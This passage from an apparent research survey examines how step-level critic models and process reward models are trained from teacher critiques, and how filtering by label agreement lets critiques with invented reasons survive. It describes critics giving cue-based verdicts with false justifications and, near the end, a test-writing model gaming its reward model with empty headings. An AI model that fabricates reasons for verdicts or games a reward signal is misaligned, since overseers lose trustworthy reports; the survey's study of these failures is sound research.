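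### Hints about the mistake

Some developers tell the teacher which steps are wrong. After seeing how often GPT-4-turbo misjudged steps, Gao and colleagues put the step labels into its prompt, so that it only had to explain them. They produced 30,000 critiques this way and had graduate students review them.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, adjust the hint to the way they obtained the flawed solution. Their pipeline, AutoMathCritique, has three ways of making one:

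- **Sampling:** A model solves the problem repeatedly until it makes a mistake. The teacher, GPT-4o, sees a reference solution.
- **Regenerating:** The model starts from a right solution and rewrites it from a chosen step with more randomness. GPT-4o sees a reference and the step where the error probably begins.
- **Inserting:** The model adds a mistake of a listed type to a right solution, then continues to a final answer. GPT-4o sees the exact location and a description of the mistake.

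GPT-4o either considers the whole solution at once to find the first error or goes through the steps in order. Xi and colleagues filtered the critiques by whether they led to successful revisions, which left 76,321 examples based on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH.

For correct solutions, Xi and colleagues give GPT-4o no hint and keep its critique only if it approves every step. *Double-Checker* (2025) likewise uses different prompts for right and wrong answers. If the two prompts produce different styles, the opening words of a critique reveal its verdict. A critic trained on such critiques then has to choose a style, and in effect a verdict, before it has checked anything.

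### Inserted errors in code

Inserting errors is useful because whoever inserts an error knows exactly what it is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early use of inserted errors to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-review model. People added bugs to model-written code and described each bug as a reviewer would. OpenAI then trained the critic by reinforcement learning from human judgments of its critiques.

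CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and the reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones. The reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, but they weren't the best available and sometimes lacked the knowledge it needed. ChatGPT without CriticGPT's training also caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers did, so only part of CriticGPT's advantage came from the training method.

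People inserted these bugs, whereas in AutoMathCritique a model inserts the mistakes. Models are cheaper, but their mistakes may be less varied.

### The dilemma

The teacher model misses errors without a hint, but when given one, it can justify a verdict that it didn't reach by checking the work. The shirt solution shows how the risk changes with the information the teacher is given.

| The teacher also knows | It still has to work out | How the critique can go wrong |
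|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether, where and why the solution is wrong | "10% of 40 is 4, so step 3 is correct." |
| The right answer is 33 | Where and why | It approves steps 1 to 3, then rejects step 4 because "the total should be 33". |
| Step 3 is wrong | Why | "10% of 40 is not 4." |
| A reference solution with a tax of 3 | Why the two solutions differ | "The tax should be 3", with no reason |
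| Step 3 taxes the full price | Nothing | It repeats the description without any sign of a check. |

The hints differ in kind as well as in amount. An error label identifies the wrong step without explaining the error. A reference solution helps the teacher explain the error, but the teacher must still find the wrong step. A description of the mistake provides both the step and the explanation, so the critique will usually be accurate, but it may contain nothing that would help a critic learn how to find such a mistake.

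Tang and colleagues observed the failure in the table's second row. Even with a reference, the teacher sometimes approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one wrong because the answers didn't match. SCRIT's check on corrections is meant to remove such critiques. On a trigonometry problem, the teacher had a reference but still failed to identify step 12 as the first wrong step.

Labels are of little use to a teacher model that can't explain them. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4-turbo as the teacher with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was also given the labels, the resulting verifier chose the right answer on 85.4% of GSM8K problems. The figure was 86.2% for a verifier trained without critiques and 87.5% with the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct as teacher. Gao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model couldn't write accurate critiques. Presumably it could use the labels to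 mark steps as wrong but often couldn't explain the errors.

However, strong teachers don't always follow the label. Gao and colleagues found that for many solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step, GPT-4's critique contradicted the "True" label it had been given. They believe these contradictions helped their verifier, which recognised 92% of 600 such solutions from the training data as faulty, compared with 74% for a verifier trained without critiques.

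### Direct comparisons of hinted and unhinted critiques

Three studies have compared critics trained on hinted and unhinted critiques, and the hinted critiques gave better results in all three. In the most carefully controlled study, Tang and colleagues applied three methods to the same problems and solutions. The teacher gets no hint in the direct method and a reference solution in the contrastive method, which is SCRIT's own. In the bug-injection method, the model inserts an error into a correct solution and then critiques the result. The table shows the scores with up to 170,000 training examples.

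| Training critiques | Correction accuracy | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Direct | about 55.1 | about 38.7 |
| Bug injection | 49.0 | unstable |
| Contrastive | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The contrastive method was already ahead with 10,000 examples, scoring 56.8 for correction and 40.2 for locating errors, and it kept improving with more data. The direct method soon stopped improving. With bug injection, correction accuracy fell as the data grew and ended below the untrained model's.

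Tang and colleagues attribute the last result to the quality of the bugs. The model mostly inserted basic arithmetic errors and mixed-up variables, such as a misused property of absolute values or the wrong price range in a word problem. Real mistakes are more varied and harder to spot, so a critic trained on simple bugs may learn to look for the wrong things. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading examples, and they didn't test it with more varied bugs. It also doesn't count against CriticGPT, because people wrote its training bugs.

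The weak result for direct critiques probably depends on the teacher. In SCRIT, the model learns from its own critiques, so without a hint it has little new to learn. *DeepCritic* trained its student on unhinted critiques from a model ten times the student's size and gained 20 points of F1, although it used a different scoring rule and the labels helped to choose the critiques.

Gao and colleagues compared 30,000 hinted critiques with 30,000 unhinted ones. Their verifier first learns to write critiques, but its final version only outputs a score. On GSM8K, it chose the right answer from 256 solutions 85.8% of the time after training on unhinted critiques, 88.2% after training on hinted ones, and 86.2% with no critiques at all. The hinted figure may be too high, because in their main results the verifier scores 88.2% with majority voting and 87.3% without it, and the 86.2% is a score without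 voting. The graduate students' review may also have improved the hinted critiques.

In *Generative Verifiers*, giving the teacher a reference solution also significantly improved the trained verifier. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues argue that critiques written without the reference remain poor even after filtering out those with wrong verdicts, because a teacher that guesses between "right" and "wrong" will be correct half the time.

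None of the three studies measured how often the critics gave a false reason for a correct verdict. *Generative Verifiers* and Gao and colleagues scored only judgments about whole solutions and the choice of answers. SCRIT's tests come closer, because the critic also has to correct the solution. But a critic could reject step 3 of the shirt solution because "10% of 40 is not 4", then solve the problem from scratch, reach 33 and still get full marks.

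## How a critic can learn the labels without learning to check

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the teacher's critiques, regardless of how the teacher wrote them. The critic can learn to give most of those words a higher probability without getting any better at checking steps.

### Where the training loss comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts them one at a time, so the loss −log P(C | P, S) is a sum over the tokens of the critique. Let V be the tokens that state a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and R all the others. Then

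loss = Σ_{t in R} −log P(c_t | P, S, c_<t) + Σ_{t in V} −log P(c_t | P, S, c_<t)

where c_t is token t and c_<t is the part of the critique before it.

The second sum is tiny. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a generative PRM called ThinkPRM on 1,000 critiques with about 8,000 step labels, or about eight per critique. The trained model's critiques are 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. If a 3,000-token critique contains eight verdicts of one token each, the verdicts make up 0.27% of its tokens.

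Verdicts make up a small share of the loss, even if they are harder to predict than other tokens. A solution with eight steps has nine possible verdicts, because the first error could be in any step or there could be no error. A critic that gives all nine equal probability has a loss of log 9, or about 2.2, on the verdict. If the other 3,000 tokens have an average loss of 0.25, their total is about 750. Perfect verdicts would then reduce the total loss by only 2.2, or 0.3%, while lowering the average loss on the other tokens by 0.01 would reduce it by 30.

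The 0.25 figure comes from models trained on solutions, not critiques. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 per token.

There is a further complication. During training, the critic predicts each token after reading the teacher's critique up to that point. Before it reaches the verdict on step 3 of the shirt solution, it has already read "The tax applies to the reduced price of 30, so it should be 3." It can predict "incorrect" from that sentence without looking at the solution. The verdict token therefore mostly teaches the critic to agree with its own critique. The real decision comes earlier, at a word such as "but" or "wait", where the critique stops following the step and starts objecting to it. (The limit of 2.2 still applies,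 because it covers everything the critique reveals about the verdict, wherever it reveals it.)

Li and colleagues found that words of this kind, including "Wait", "Actually" and "Perhaps", were among the hardest to predict. After training, about 75% of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a loss below 0.1. When the team trained the same models on gpt-oss-120b's solutions to the same problems, the loss stayed near 0.6, yet the models did better. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 50.5% on five mathematics tests, compared with 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. A low training loss can mean only that the text contains a lot of predictable filler, so it is poor evidence that a critic has learned to check.

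Developers could give a critic's verdicts more weight in training, but this would reward any method of predicting them, including relying on a cue instead of checking the step. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) uses a similar weighting for models that use tools, whose training data tend to follow fixed formats. It separates boilerplate from reasoning and gives more weight to whichever has the higher loss, usually the reasoning.

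Suppose half the steps in a dataset are wrong and some cue predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69, per verdict, and using the cue reduces this to 0.33. Learning to check the steps could remove the rest. But checking is usually much harder to learn, and only one example in ten favors it over the cue, because the two give the same verdict on the others.

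### How many steps are wrong, and where

A cue leads to label imitation only if it correlates with the labels and the critic's verdicts come to depend on it. Researchers have measured the correlation for several cues but have rarely isolated the critic's dependence on them.

The simplest cue is the share of wrong steps. A critic that can't tell right steps from wrong ones minimizes its loss by giving every step the average probability of being right. In PRM800K that is 73.1%, so the critic would approve every step. A critic with some ability to check would still start from odds of 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of approval. It should reject a step only if the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely in a wrong step as in a right one. This threshold is best for new solutions with the same share of errors, but too lenient where errors are more common.

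Agrawal and colleagues blame this imbalance for the leniency of PRMs, but GPT-4o, a general-purpose model in the same comparison, was also lenient. It accepted 82.9% of correct steps and rejected only 58.2% of wrong ones, so unbalanced PRM training data may not fully explain the leniency.

Tang and colleagues varied the share of wrong solutions in training sets of 10,000 examples. F1 for locating errors was 38.1 when a quarter of the solutions were wrong, 40.2 when half were, and 41.0 when three quarters were. They suggest that more wrong solutions give the critic more kinds of mistake to learn from. But a critic that had only become more likely to report errors could also score higher, and F1 alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

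The position of the first error is also predictable from the difficulty of the problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found a strong correlation between the two. Its labelling method uses difficulty to choose the step where it starts searching for the error, which in one illustration finds the error in two tries instead of three. A critic could learn the same relationship and name a likely step without reading it.

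Models misplace errors in consistent directions. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) compared the true positions of errors with the positions several models reported. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM tended to report errors too early, which matches the early labels that Monte Carlo continuation gives on hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini tended to report them too late.

A model may report an error late because it overlooks the first error and notices only its consequences, rather than because it relies on a cue. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of step labels for tool-using agents, supports this explanation. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *MPBench* (2025), a test with images, found that some models judged later steps more accurately, and suggests that they either benefited from more context or had training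 data biased toward later steps. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to move the same error to different positions and see whether the verdict moved with it.

### The style of the solution and traces of inserted errors

If a strong model wrote most of the right solutions in a dataset and a weak model wrote most of the wrong ones, a critic could predict the labels from layout and phrasing. This is plausible but unproven for step-level critics in mathematics, and one result is weak evidence against it. Tang and colleagues normally trained critics on solutions from seven models, but they also trained some on solutions from a single model, so that differences in style between models couldn't reveal the labels. The single-model critics had F1 scores from 39.2 to 40.9, compared with 40.2 for the critic trained on the mixture of all seven. If that critic had relied heavily on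 those differences, removing them would probably have changed the score more.

Preference judgments provide stronger evidence that style matters. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. Depending on the judge and the test set, the judges chose the better answer 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. The judges clearly responded to surface quality, although they may have inherited this tendency from their base models.

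Inserted errors can leave traces of their own. Suppose a program changes the first line of the shirt solution to "25% of 40 is 12" but leaves the second line as "The reduced price is 30." A critic could find the error by looking for the mismatch between the two lines. A model that had made this mistake itself would have gone on to write 28. Agrawal and colleagues warn about such traces but don't measure their effect.

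*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring it. The experiment trained a model to notice and correct errors inserted into its reasoning. The model learned to correct inserted errors reliably but not its own, even though the inserted errors covered the overall range of real ones. This shows that the skill doesn't transfer well, but not that traces are the reason, because real errors also depend more on their context. The experiment also tested self-correction rather than criticism of another model's work.

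### A wrong final answer

A critic can often detect a wrong solution without reading its steps. It may solve the problem itself and get a different answer, or the solution's answer may be impossible, such as a negative number of people. If the critic has to name a wrong step, the last one is an easy choice because the answer appears there.

This strategy can score well. Suppose that in 45% of the wrong solutions in a test, the label says the first error is in the last step. A critic solves every problem correctly and compares its answer with the solution's. If the answers match, it approves everything. If they differ, it approves every step except the last. Suppose also that every right solution ends in the right answer and every wrong one in a wrong answer. The critic then accepts all the right solutions, so b = 100%, and names the labelled step in 45% of the wrong ones, so a = 45%:

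F1 = 2 × 0.45 × 1.00 / 1.45 = 62%

The critic reaches this score without finding any errors by inspecting the steps. If it could solve only 80% of the problems, it would reject a fifth of the correct solutions and its F1 would be 58%. The score depends more on how often the labels place the error in the last step. If they did so for only 20% of errors, F1 would be 33% even if the critic solved every problem. Since ProcessBench errors cluster in the early steps, this strategy would score much lower there. It would also miss every faulty step in a solution that reached the right answer.

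A critic can learn this strategy directly from its training critiques. SCRIT's teacher, for example, sometimes blamed the last step in this way. When Tang and colleagues left out the check meant to remove such critiques, F1 for locating errors fell from 40.2 to 37.2, while accuracy in correcting solutions fell only from 56.8% to 56.0%. This difference is expected, because a critic that blames the last step can still correct the answer. However, the check also removes other faulty critiques, so the last-step critiques may account for only part of the drop.

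PRMs that output only scores show a related pattern. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, used several open PRMs to score eight solutions per problem and recorded which step in each solution scored lowest. For four of the PRMs (*Math-Shepherd*'s, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and two versions of EurusPRM), it was the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. The proportion was much lower for the Qwen team's own two PRMs, which were trained on filtered data. The team concludes that the four had moved from judging the process toward judging the outcome.

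A PRM may give the last step a low score because that step really is wrong, so a better test is whether the PRM still finds errors when the final answer is right. The Qwen team's results allow a rough comparison on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The share of errors that the four PRMs found was 5 to 17 percentage points lower in the 94 flawed solutions with right answers than in all flawed solutions. The Qwen team's own PRMs did about as well or slightly better on those 94. This suggests that the four depended partly on the answer. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, though, the difference was at most about 2 points for each of the four, perhaps because they found few errors there overall.

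### The critic's own earlier verdicts

A critic that writes its verdicts in sequence has the earlier ones in its context when it judges the next step. Khalifa and colleagues observed that after ThinkPRM judged one step incorrect, it was more likely to judge later steps incorrect too. They call this "step label interference" but did not measure its size.

A critic is sometimes justified in basing later labels on earlier ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* assigns labels to prefixes, meaning everything up to a given step. If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so once a critic has correctly labeled one prefix "incorrect", it should give every longer prefix the same label.

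Relying on an earlier verdict can cause errors when that verdict is wrong. Khalifa and colleagues kept only training critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels, so every earlier verdict ThinkPRM saw in training agreed with the labels. In use, the earlier verdicts are its own, and some are wrong. Training therefore encourages it to rely on them more than it should. If it wrongly rejected step 1 of the shirt solution, it might also reject step 2 without checking the subtraction.

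If a critic rejects later steps because it rejected an earlier one, its ProcessBench F1 doesn't fall any further, because only the first rejected step counts. Its score could suffer more if earlier approvals influenced it, since after approving several steps it might also approve the first wrong one. That is plausible, but Khalifa and colleagues describe only rejections leading to more rejections.

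### Judges that became classifiers

Huang and colleagues asked what fine-tuned judges learn when all these cues are available together. They trained three kinds of judge on the same data:

- a 7-billion-parameter language model that generates its judgment as text;
- the same model with a new output layer that gives only a score or a class;
- DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size that doesn't generate text.

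On the test set for JudgeLM, one of the four published judges, the three were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% accurate. Their predictions also agreed much more with each other than with GPT-4's. (DeBERTa did far worse on one other test set, possibly because many of the texts in that set were too long to fit in the model's input.) Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers.

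The published judges had also become less responsive to instructions. When prompted to explain their reasoning before judging, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their original output format. Auto-J and Prometheus performed about equally well whether or not the prompt specified a quality to judge, such as factual accuracy.

The comparison shows that a model could reach those scores without writing any reasons, so the scores aren't evidence of reasoning. The text-generating judges may still have reasoned, because models trained on the same labels could agree for good reasons as well as bad ones. These judges also assessed whole answers and used base models that are now old. Results differ for ThinkPRM, which checks individual steps. When Khalifa and colleagues used it to choose among answers, it outperformed a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K, by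 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. ThinkPRM's own training critiques covered neither subject.

### Whether the critique should come first

A language model writes from left to right, so if it gives the verdict first, nothing in the critique can change it, and any checking has to happen in the model's internal computation before it writes anything. If the critique comes first, a calculation in the critique can change the verdict, but the model may still commit to a verdict in the critique's opening words. Step-level critics usually critique each step and give its verdict before moving to the next.

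*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the verdict before the critique with giving it after, for judges of open-ended medical and scientific answers. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether an answer met each of a list of criteria. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then decided whether each critique supported its verdict. Critique and verdict were more consistent when the verdict came first in seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. Putting the verdict first also gave higher accuracy than either putting the critique first or writing no critique in five of the eight.

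The study suggests that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict, which would be a good reason to ask such a judge for the verdict first. But giving the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria that answers met and fewer of those that answers failed, which is a drawback in a critic whose job is to find errors. The study also used prompted judges rather than models fine-tuned on critiques. Giving the verdict first would probably do more harm in mathematics, where a check may take several lines of calculation.

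The consistency score doesn't measure checking, whether the critic gives its verdict or its explanation first. GPT-OSS-120B was instructed to assess whether the explanation logically supported the verdict, not whether the explanation was true. In "10% of 40 is not 4, so step 3 is wrong", the reason supports the verdict but is false. A critic could choose its verdict from a cue, write any claim that would justify it, and be perfectly consistent every time. Higher consistency with the verdict first is unsurprising, because the critic writes its explanation to fit a verdict it has already given.

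Putting the critique before the verdict still seems better for a critic that is supposed to check steps, because the written work can affect the verdict only if it comes first. A separate test is needed to show whether it does.

### When form and cues are useful

Learning the form of a critique can help a model. Before training, the reasoning models that Khalifa and colleagues used often gave no readable verdict. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words in the prompt could move F1 by 3 or 4 points. After fine-tuning on 1,000 critiques, all four models scored higher on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points. The critiques more likely taught it to apply what it already knew and to finish with a verdict that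 a program could read, since 1,000 examples are hardly enough to teach that much mathematics.

A single critique can also contain both real checking and text that only looks like checking. In one of ThinkPRM's examples, a solution finds the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The critic correctly recalculates the original area as 40 and works out that the cut removes three small faces but exposes three new ones. After approving every step, it adds a "Wait", notes that some cuts do change the surface area, and dismisses the doubt without calculating anything.

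If the critic's own answer is right and the solution's is different, the solution must contain an error. A human examiner would use this evidence, and it may be enough for ranking whole solutions. It can also help locate the error. A critic that gets 33 for the shirt can compare its work with the solution line by line until they differ, where the critic has a tax of 3 and the solution has a tax of 4. This identifies both the wrong step and the reason it is wrong. The last-step strategy starts from the same evidence but leaves out the comparison.

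This use of the answer depends on the critic being able to solve the problem. When a problem is too hard for the critic, its own answer will often be wrong, and it will reject correct solutions because they disagree with that answer. Scalable oversight most needs critics for these hard problems, where the critic has to judge the steps instead of comparing answers.

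## Filtering critiques by agreement with the labels

Developers rarely train on every critique a teacher model writes. The easiest way to remove bad ones is a label-match filter, which keeps a critique only if its verdict agrees with the error label. A program can filter hundreds of thousands of critiques this way because it compares only the verdicts with the labels, but this also means it can't distinguish the sound critique of the shirt solution from the unsound one. How much the filter helps depends on how often a teacher can reach the right verdict without checking the solution.

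### The recipe for ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues used a label-match filter to build the 1,000 training critiques for ThinkPRM. The solutions and the human labels came from PRM800K. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, which did not see the labels. The procedure had five steps:

1. Sampling: The teacher writes four critiques of each solution. The prompt asks for a critique of every step followed by "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and tells the teacher to stop at the first wrong step.
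2. Extraction: A program reads the boxed words and discards critiques with missing or malformed verdicts.
3. Matching: The program keeps a critique only if every verdict agrees with the human label for that step.
4. Length: It discards critiques of more than 4,096 tokens.
5. Balancing: The final set has roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

The filter had many critiques to remove. With the same prompt, the teacher had F1 scores of 40.1 and 36.6 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, compared with 39.1 and 32.7 for random guessing. These scores seem to measure only whether the critic noticed that a solution was wrong, since randomly guessing the exact step would score much lower. PRM800K's problems are easier, so the teacher probably did better on those.

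Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned the teacher on its own filtered critiques. It then scored about 73 on both parts, without learning from any stronger model. But the teacher had already scored 65.4 and 69.0 before fine-tuning when prompted for the number of the first wrong step, so a better output format may account for much of the gain.

The filter tests the teacher much more strictly on incorrect solutions than on correct ones. If a teacher approved every step without reading it, the filter would keep all of its critiques of correct solutions and discard only its critiques of incorrect ones. Khalifa and colleagues print a training example in which the critique mostly restates each step and approves it, for a correct seven-step solution that finds the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet. This does no harm here, but it doesn't show whether the teacher would have noticed a mistake.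 Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist" in the filtered data.

### How much of the verdict has to match

Suppose the teacher approves the first three steps of the shirt solution and then rejects step 4 because "the total should be 33". A filter that checks only the judgment of the whole solution against the label will keep this critique, since the solution is wrong, but one that checks the first wrong step will discard it, since the first error is labeled at step 3.

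For a critique that stops at the first error, comparing every step with the labels gives the same result as comparing only the location of the first error, because naming step 3 as the first error already implies that steps 1 and 2 are right. The two rules differ only if the teacher keeps judging steps after the first error or contradicts itself.

Khalifa and colleagues compared step-level matching with a looser, outcome-based rule, which kept a critique if its verdict on the last step agreed with whether the solution's final answer was right. The looser rule kept 128,000 critiques, and step-level matching kept 65,000. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on each set and used it to guide a small model through competition problems, scoring possible next steps so that only the most promising solutions continued. The PRM trained on the step-matched set was clearly better.

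This is good evidence for step-level matching, but the looser rule differs in two ways. It ignores the intermediate verdicts, and it uses final answers in place of human labels. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, the looser rule keeps critiques that approve every step and discards those that end by rejecting the solution. The comparison can't show how much harm each difference does. It also used only 100 problems and measured final answers, not whether the PRM found errors.

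Training on the 65,000 critiques gave better results on mathematics than training on the original 1,000, but somewhat worse results on other subjects. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the subjects. The result is also consistent with the critic having learned more of the cues specific to PRM800K.

A filter that keeps critiques whose judgments match the labels on every step doesn't check the reasons they give. *DeepCritic* (Yang et al.) includes an example in which the finished critic reviews a solution about the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This is false for n = 0, because 1 × 2 is 2, but the remainder of 2² is 4. The critic misses this error, objects to a claim about 2⁸ that the step doesn't make, and approves the step anyway. It then rejects step 4. If the label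 placed the first error in step 4, a label-match filter would keep this critique.

### How many guesses get through

Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice of rule can do. Suppose that 40% of a teacher's critiques are guesses with invented reasons, and that the other 60% come from real checks, which reach the labelled verdict 90% of the time. If a guess matches the label with probability s, the share of guesses among the surviving critiques is

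0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6 × 0.9)

| What the critique has to match | Chance that a guess passes | Guesses among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution is right or wrong | 50% | 27% |
| One of nine options (eight steps or "no error") | 11% | 8% |
| One of nine options, when position cues help the guess | 40% | 23% |
| A label that the teacher has already seen | 100% | 40% |

In the last row, the real checks all pass too. Requiring the exact step removes most of the guesses if the teacher guesses blindly. If errors tend to fall in predictable places and the teacher guesses those places, the strict rule does little better than the lenient one.

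The filter can also make a cue look more reliable than it is. In the third row, the position cue is right for 40% of all solutions. After filtering, it is right for every remaining guess and 40% of the remaining checks, or 54% of the remaining examples overall. Because the filter removes the guesses where the cue was wrong, training on the remaining examples encourages a critic to rely more on the cue.

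Sampling several critiques per solution weakens the filter further if the developer keeps any one that matches the labels. Suppose the teacher can check 60% of the solutions and guesses on the rest, with a one-in-nine chance of matching each time. With one attempt per solution, guesses make up 7% of the critiques that pass the filter. With four attempts, they make up 20%, and with 16, they make up 36%, close to their 40% share before filtering.

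Yang and colleagues' procedure has this weakness. They kept a solution only if the in-depth critique of every step agreed with the human label, but for each step they sampled 16 in-depth critiques and picked one at random from those that matched. Suppose a step is wrong and the teacher rejects it only 5% of the time. The step still has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of passing, because only one of the 16 critiques has to reject it. ThinkPRM's rule was stricter because one continuous critique had to get all its verdicts right.

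This makes it harder to interpret the 565 wrong steps (of 4,100) that the teacher had first approved. Yang and colleagues present these as cases in which a second, deeper look corrected the first, and want the critic to learn this kind of self-correction. Some probably are. In others, the teacher may simply have written "incorrect" in one critique out of 16 and then supplied a reason. The two can't be told apart from the count, because it includes only steps for which at least one critique matched the label.

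A developer could require most of the samples to match, not just one. In the example with one chance in nine, a teacher that guesses would match at least three times out of four only 0.5% of the time, while a teacher that checks would do so 95% of the time. This stricter rule would also discard many hard solutions on which the teacher is sometimes right for good reasons, and it works only if the guesses vary between samples. Khalifa and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same response each time, so a verdict based on a cue would probably recur in all four samples.

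### Teachers that have seen the label, and labels that are wrong

If the teacher has seen the error label, its agreement with the label isn't evidence that it checked the step. A capable teacher will nearly always repeat the verdict it was given, so the filter will remove little except malformed text. If a developer reports that 99% of critiques written this way passed a label-match filter, that figure measures how often the teacher followed the prompt.

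The filter can remove useful critiques, such as those where GPT-4 contradicted the "True" label that Gao and colleagues gave a flawed solution.

With an unhinted teacher, the filter removes some wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, that each label records only whether the solution is right, and that the teacher is the one in the first row of the table. When a solution is mislabelled, a critique based on a real check passes the filter only if the check reaches the wrong conclusion, which happens 10% of the time. A critique based on a guess passes half the time. Filtering therefore reduces mislabelled solutions from 10% of the data to about 4%.

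The remaining 4%, however, are particularly harmful. If a correct solution is labeled wrong, a critique can agree with the label only by giving a false reason, so the filter in effect selects plausible arguments for a false verdict. With a hinted teacher, all 10% would remain, each with such an argument.

### Consensus filtering

A label-match filter requires the teacher to agree with the label. Consensus filtering applies the same idea one stage earlier, by requiring the Monte Carlo label and the judge's label to agree on where the error is. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, applied it to the 860,000 solutions they had labelled both ways and kept about 40%.

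On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the data kept by consensus filtering did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, with less than half the data. The three PRMs differed very little on best-of-8 selection.

The team's released models suggest that the method can produce a critic that outperforms its judge. These models were also trained on consensus-filtered data, but from a larger collection of solutions. The 7-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that served as the judge. On the OlympiadBench problems, it found 55.7% of the errors, compared with the judge's 38.7%, but it accepted fewer of the correct solutions (85.5%, compared with the judge's 92.6%).

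The judge had also given every label in the filtered data, so a PRM that only copied the judge should not have found so many more errors. A likely explanation is that the filter removed many solutions in which the judge had overlooked an error. But the smaller experiment showed no such advantage over the judge's labels, so the amount of data and the choice of solutions probably mattered too.

Consensus works well when the two methods make different mistakes. A judge tends to overlook errors, while Monte Carlo labels often mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems, so a solution is kept only if neither mistake affected it. On easier problems, though, Monte Carlo labels also mark wrong steps as correct because the completer recovers from the error, which is the same kind of mistake the judge makes.

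Step 3 of the shirt solution shows how filtering by agreement can make labels less accurate. Under the earlier assumption that 20% of continuations recover, the hard Monte Carlo method labels this wrong step correct 83% of the time. Suppose the judge overlooks the error 60% of the time, independently of the continuations. The two methods then agree that the step is correct 50% of the time and that it is wrong 7% of the time, and the filter discards the other 43%. Of the labels that remain, 88% mark the step as correct, a higher error rate than either method has alone. If the judge and the completer were related models, their mistakes would probably coincide even more often.

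Consensus filtering has since spread to code. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM to score a model's reasoning as it writes tests for faulty programs. The model typically explains the bug, designs an input that should trigger it, and predicts the output of a correct program. Gan and colleagues ran eight continuations from each step and generally counted the step as good if continuations started after it succeeded at least 90% as often as those started before it. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, then judged each step separately, and the researchers kept a solution only if both methods agreed on all its steps.

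The filter kept 69,400 of 165,700 step labels, or 42%. If the two methods had labelled steps independently at their overall approval rates, they would have agreed on all three steps of a solution only about 13% of the time. They were therefore responding to something in common, which might be the quality of the reasoning or a shared cue. The filter barely changed the mix of labels. Of the remaining steps, 53.9% were approved, compared with 55.9% for the Monte Carlo labels and 53.0% for the judge's.

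Gan and colleagues then checked 450 step labels by hand, on examples kept out of training, and changed 46. If these labels had passed the same filter, about one in ten of the labels it kept was wrong. The true figure could be higher, since reviewers who start from an existing label may leave some mistakes uncorrected.

When Gan and colleagues used the resulting PRM's scores to reward every attempt by a test-writing model, the model sometimes printed the required headings with almost nothing beneath them. One "bug analysis" read only "Logical flaw." The model produced working tests for 23.3% of tasks, compared with 27.7% when the PRM's scores counted only for tests that worked. Gan and colleagues explain that the PRM was trained on meaningful reasoning and behaved unpredictably on empty templates. Filtering by agreement can't correct this problem, because neither labeller was given text of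 that kind to label.

A developer who kept the judge's written critiques as well as its verdicts would be filtering the critiques by whether their verdicts match Monte Carlo labels. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo labels this way when there are no human labels. The critiques that passed the filter would then include explanations of why a mistaken step is correct, in cases where later steps can repair the mistake.

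### Balancing right and wrong solutions

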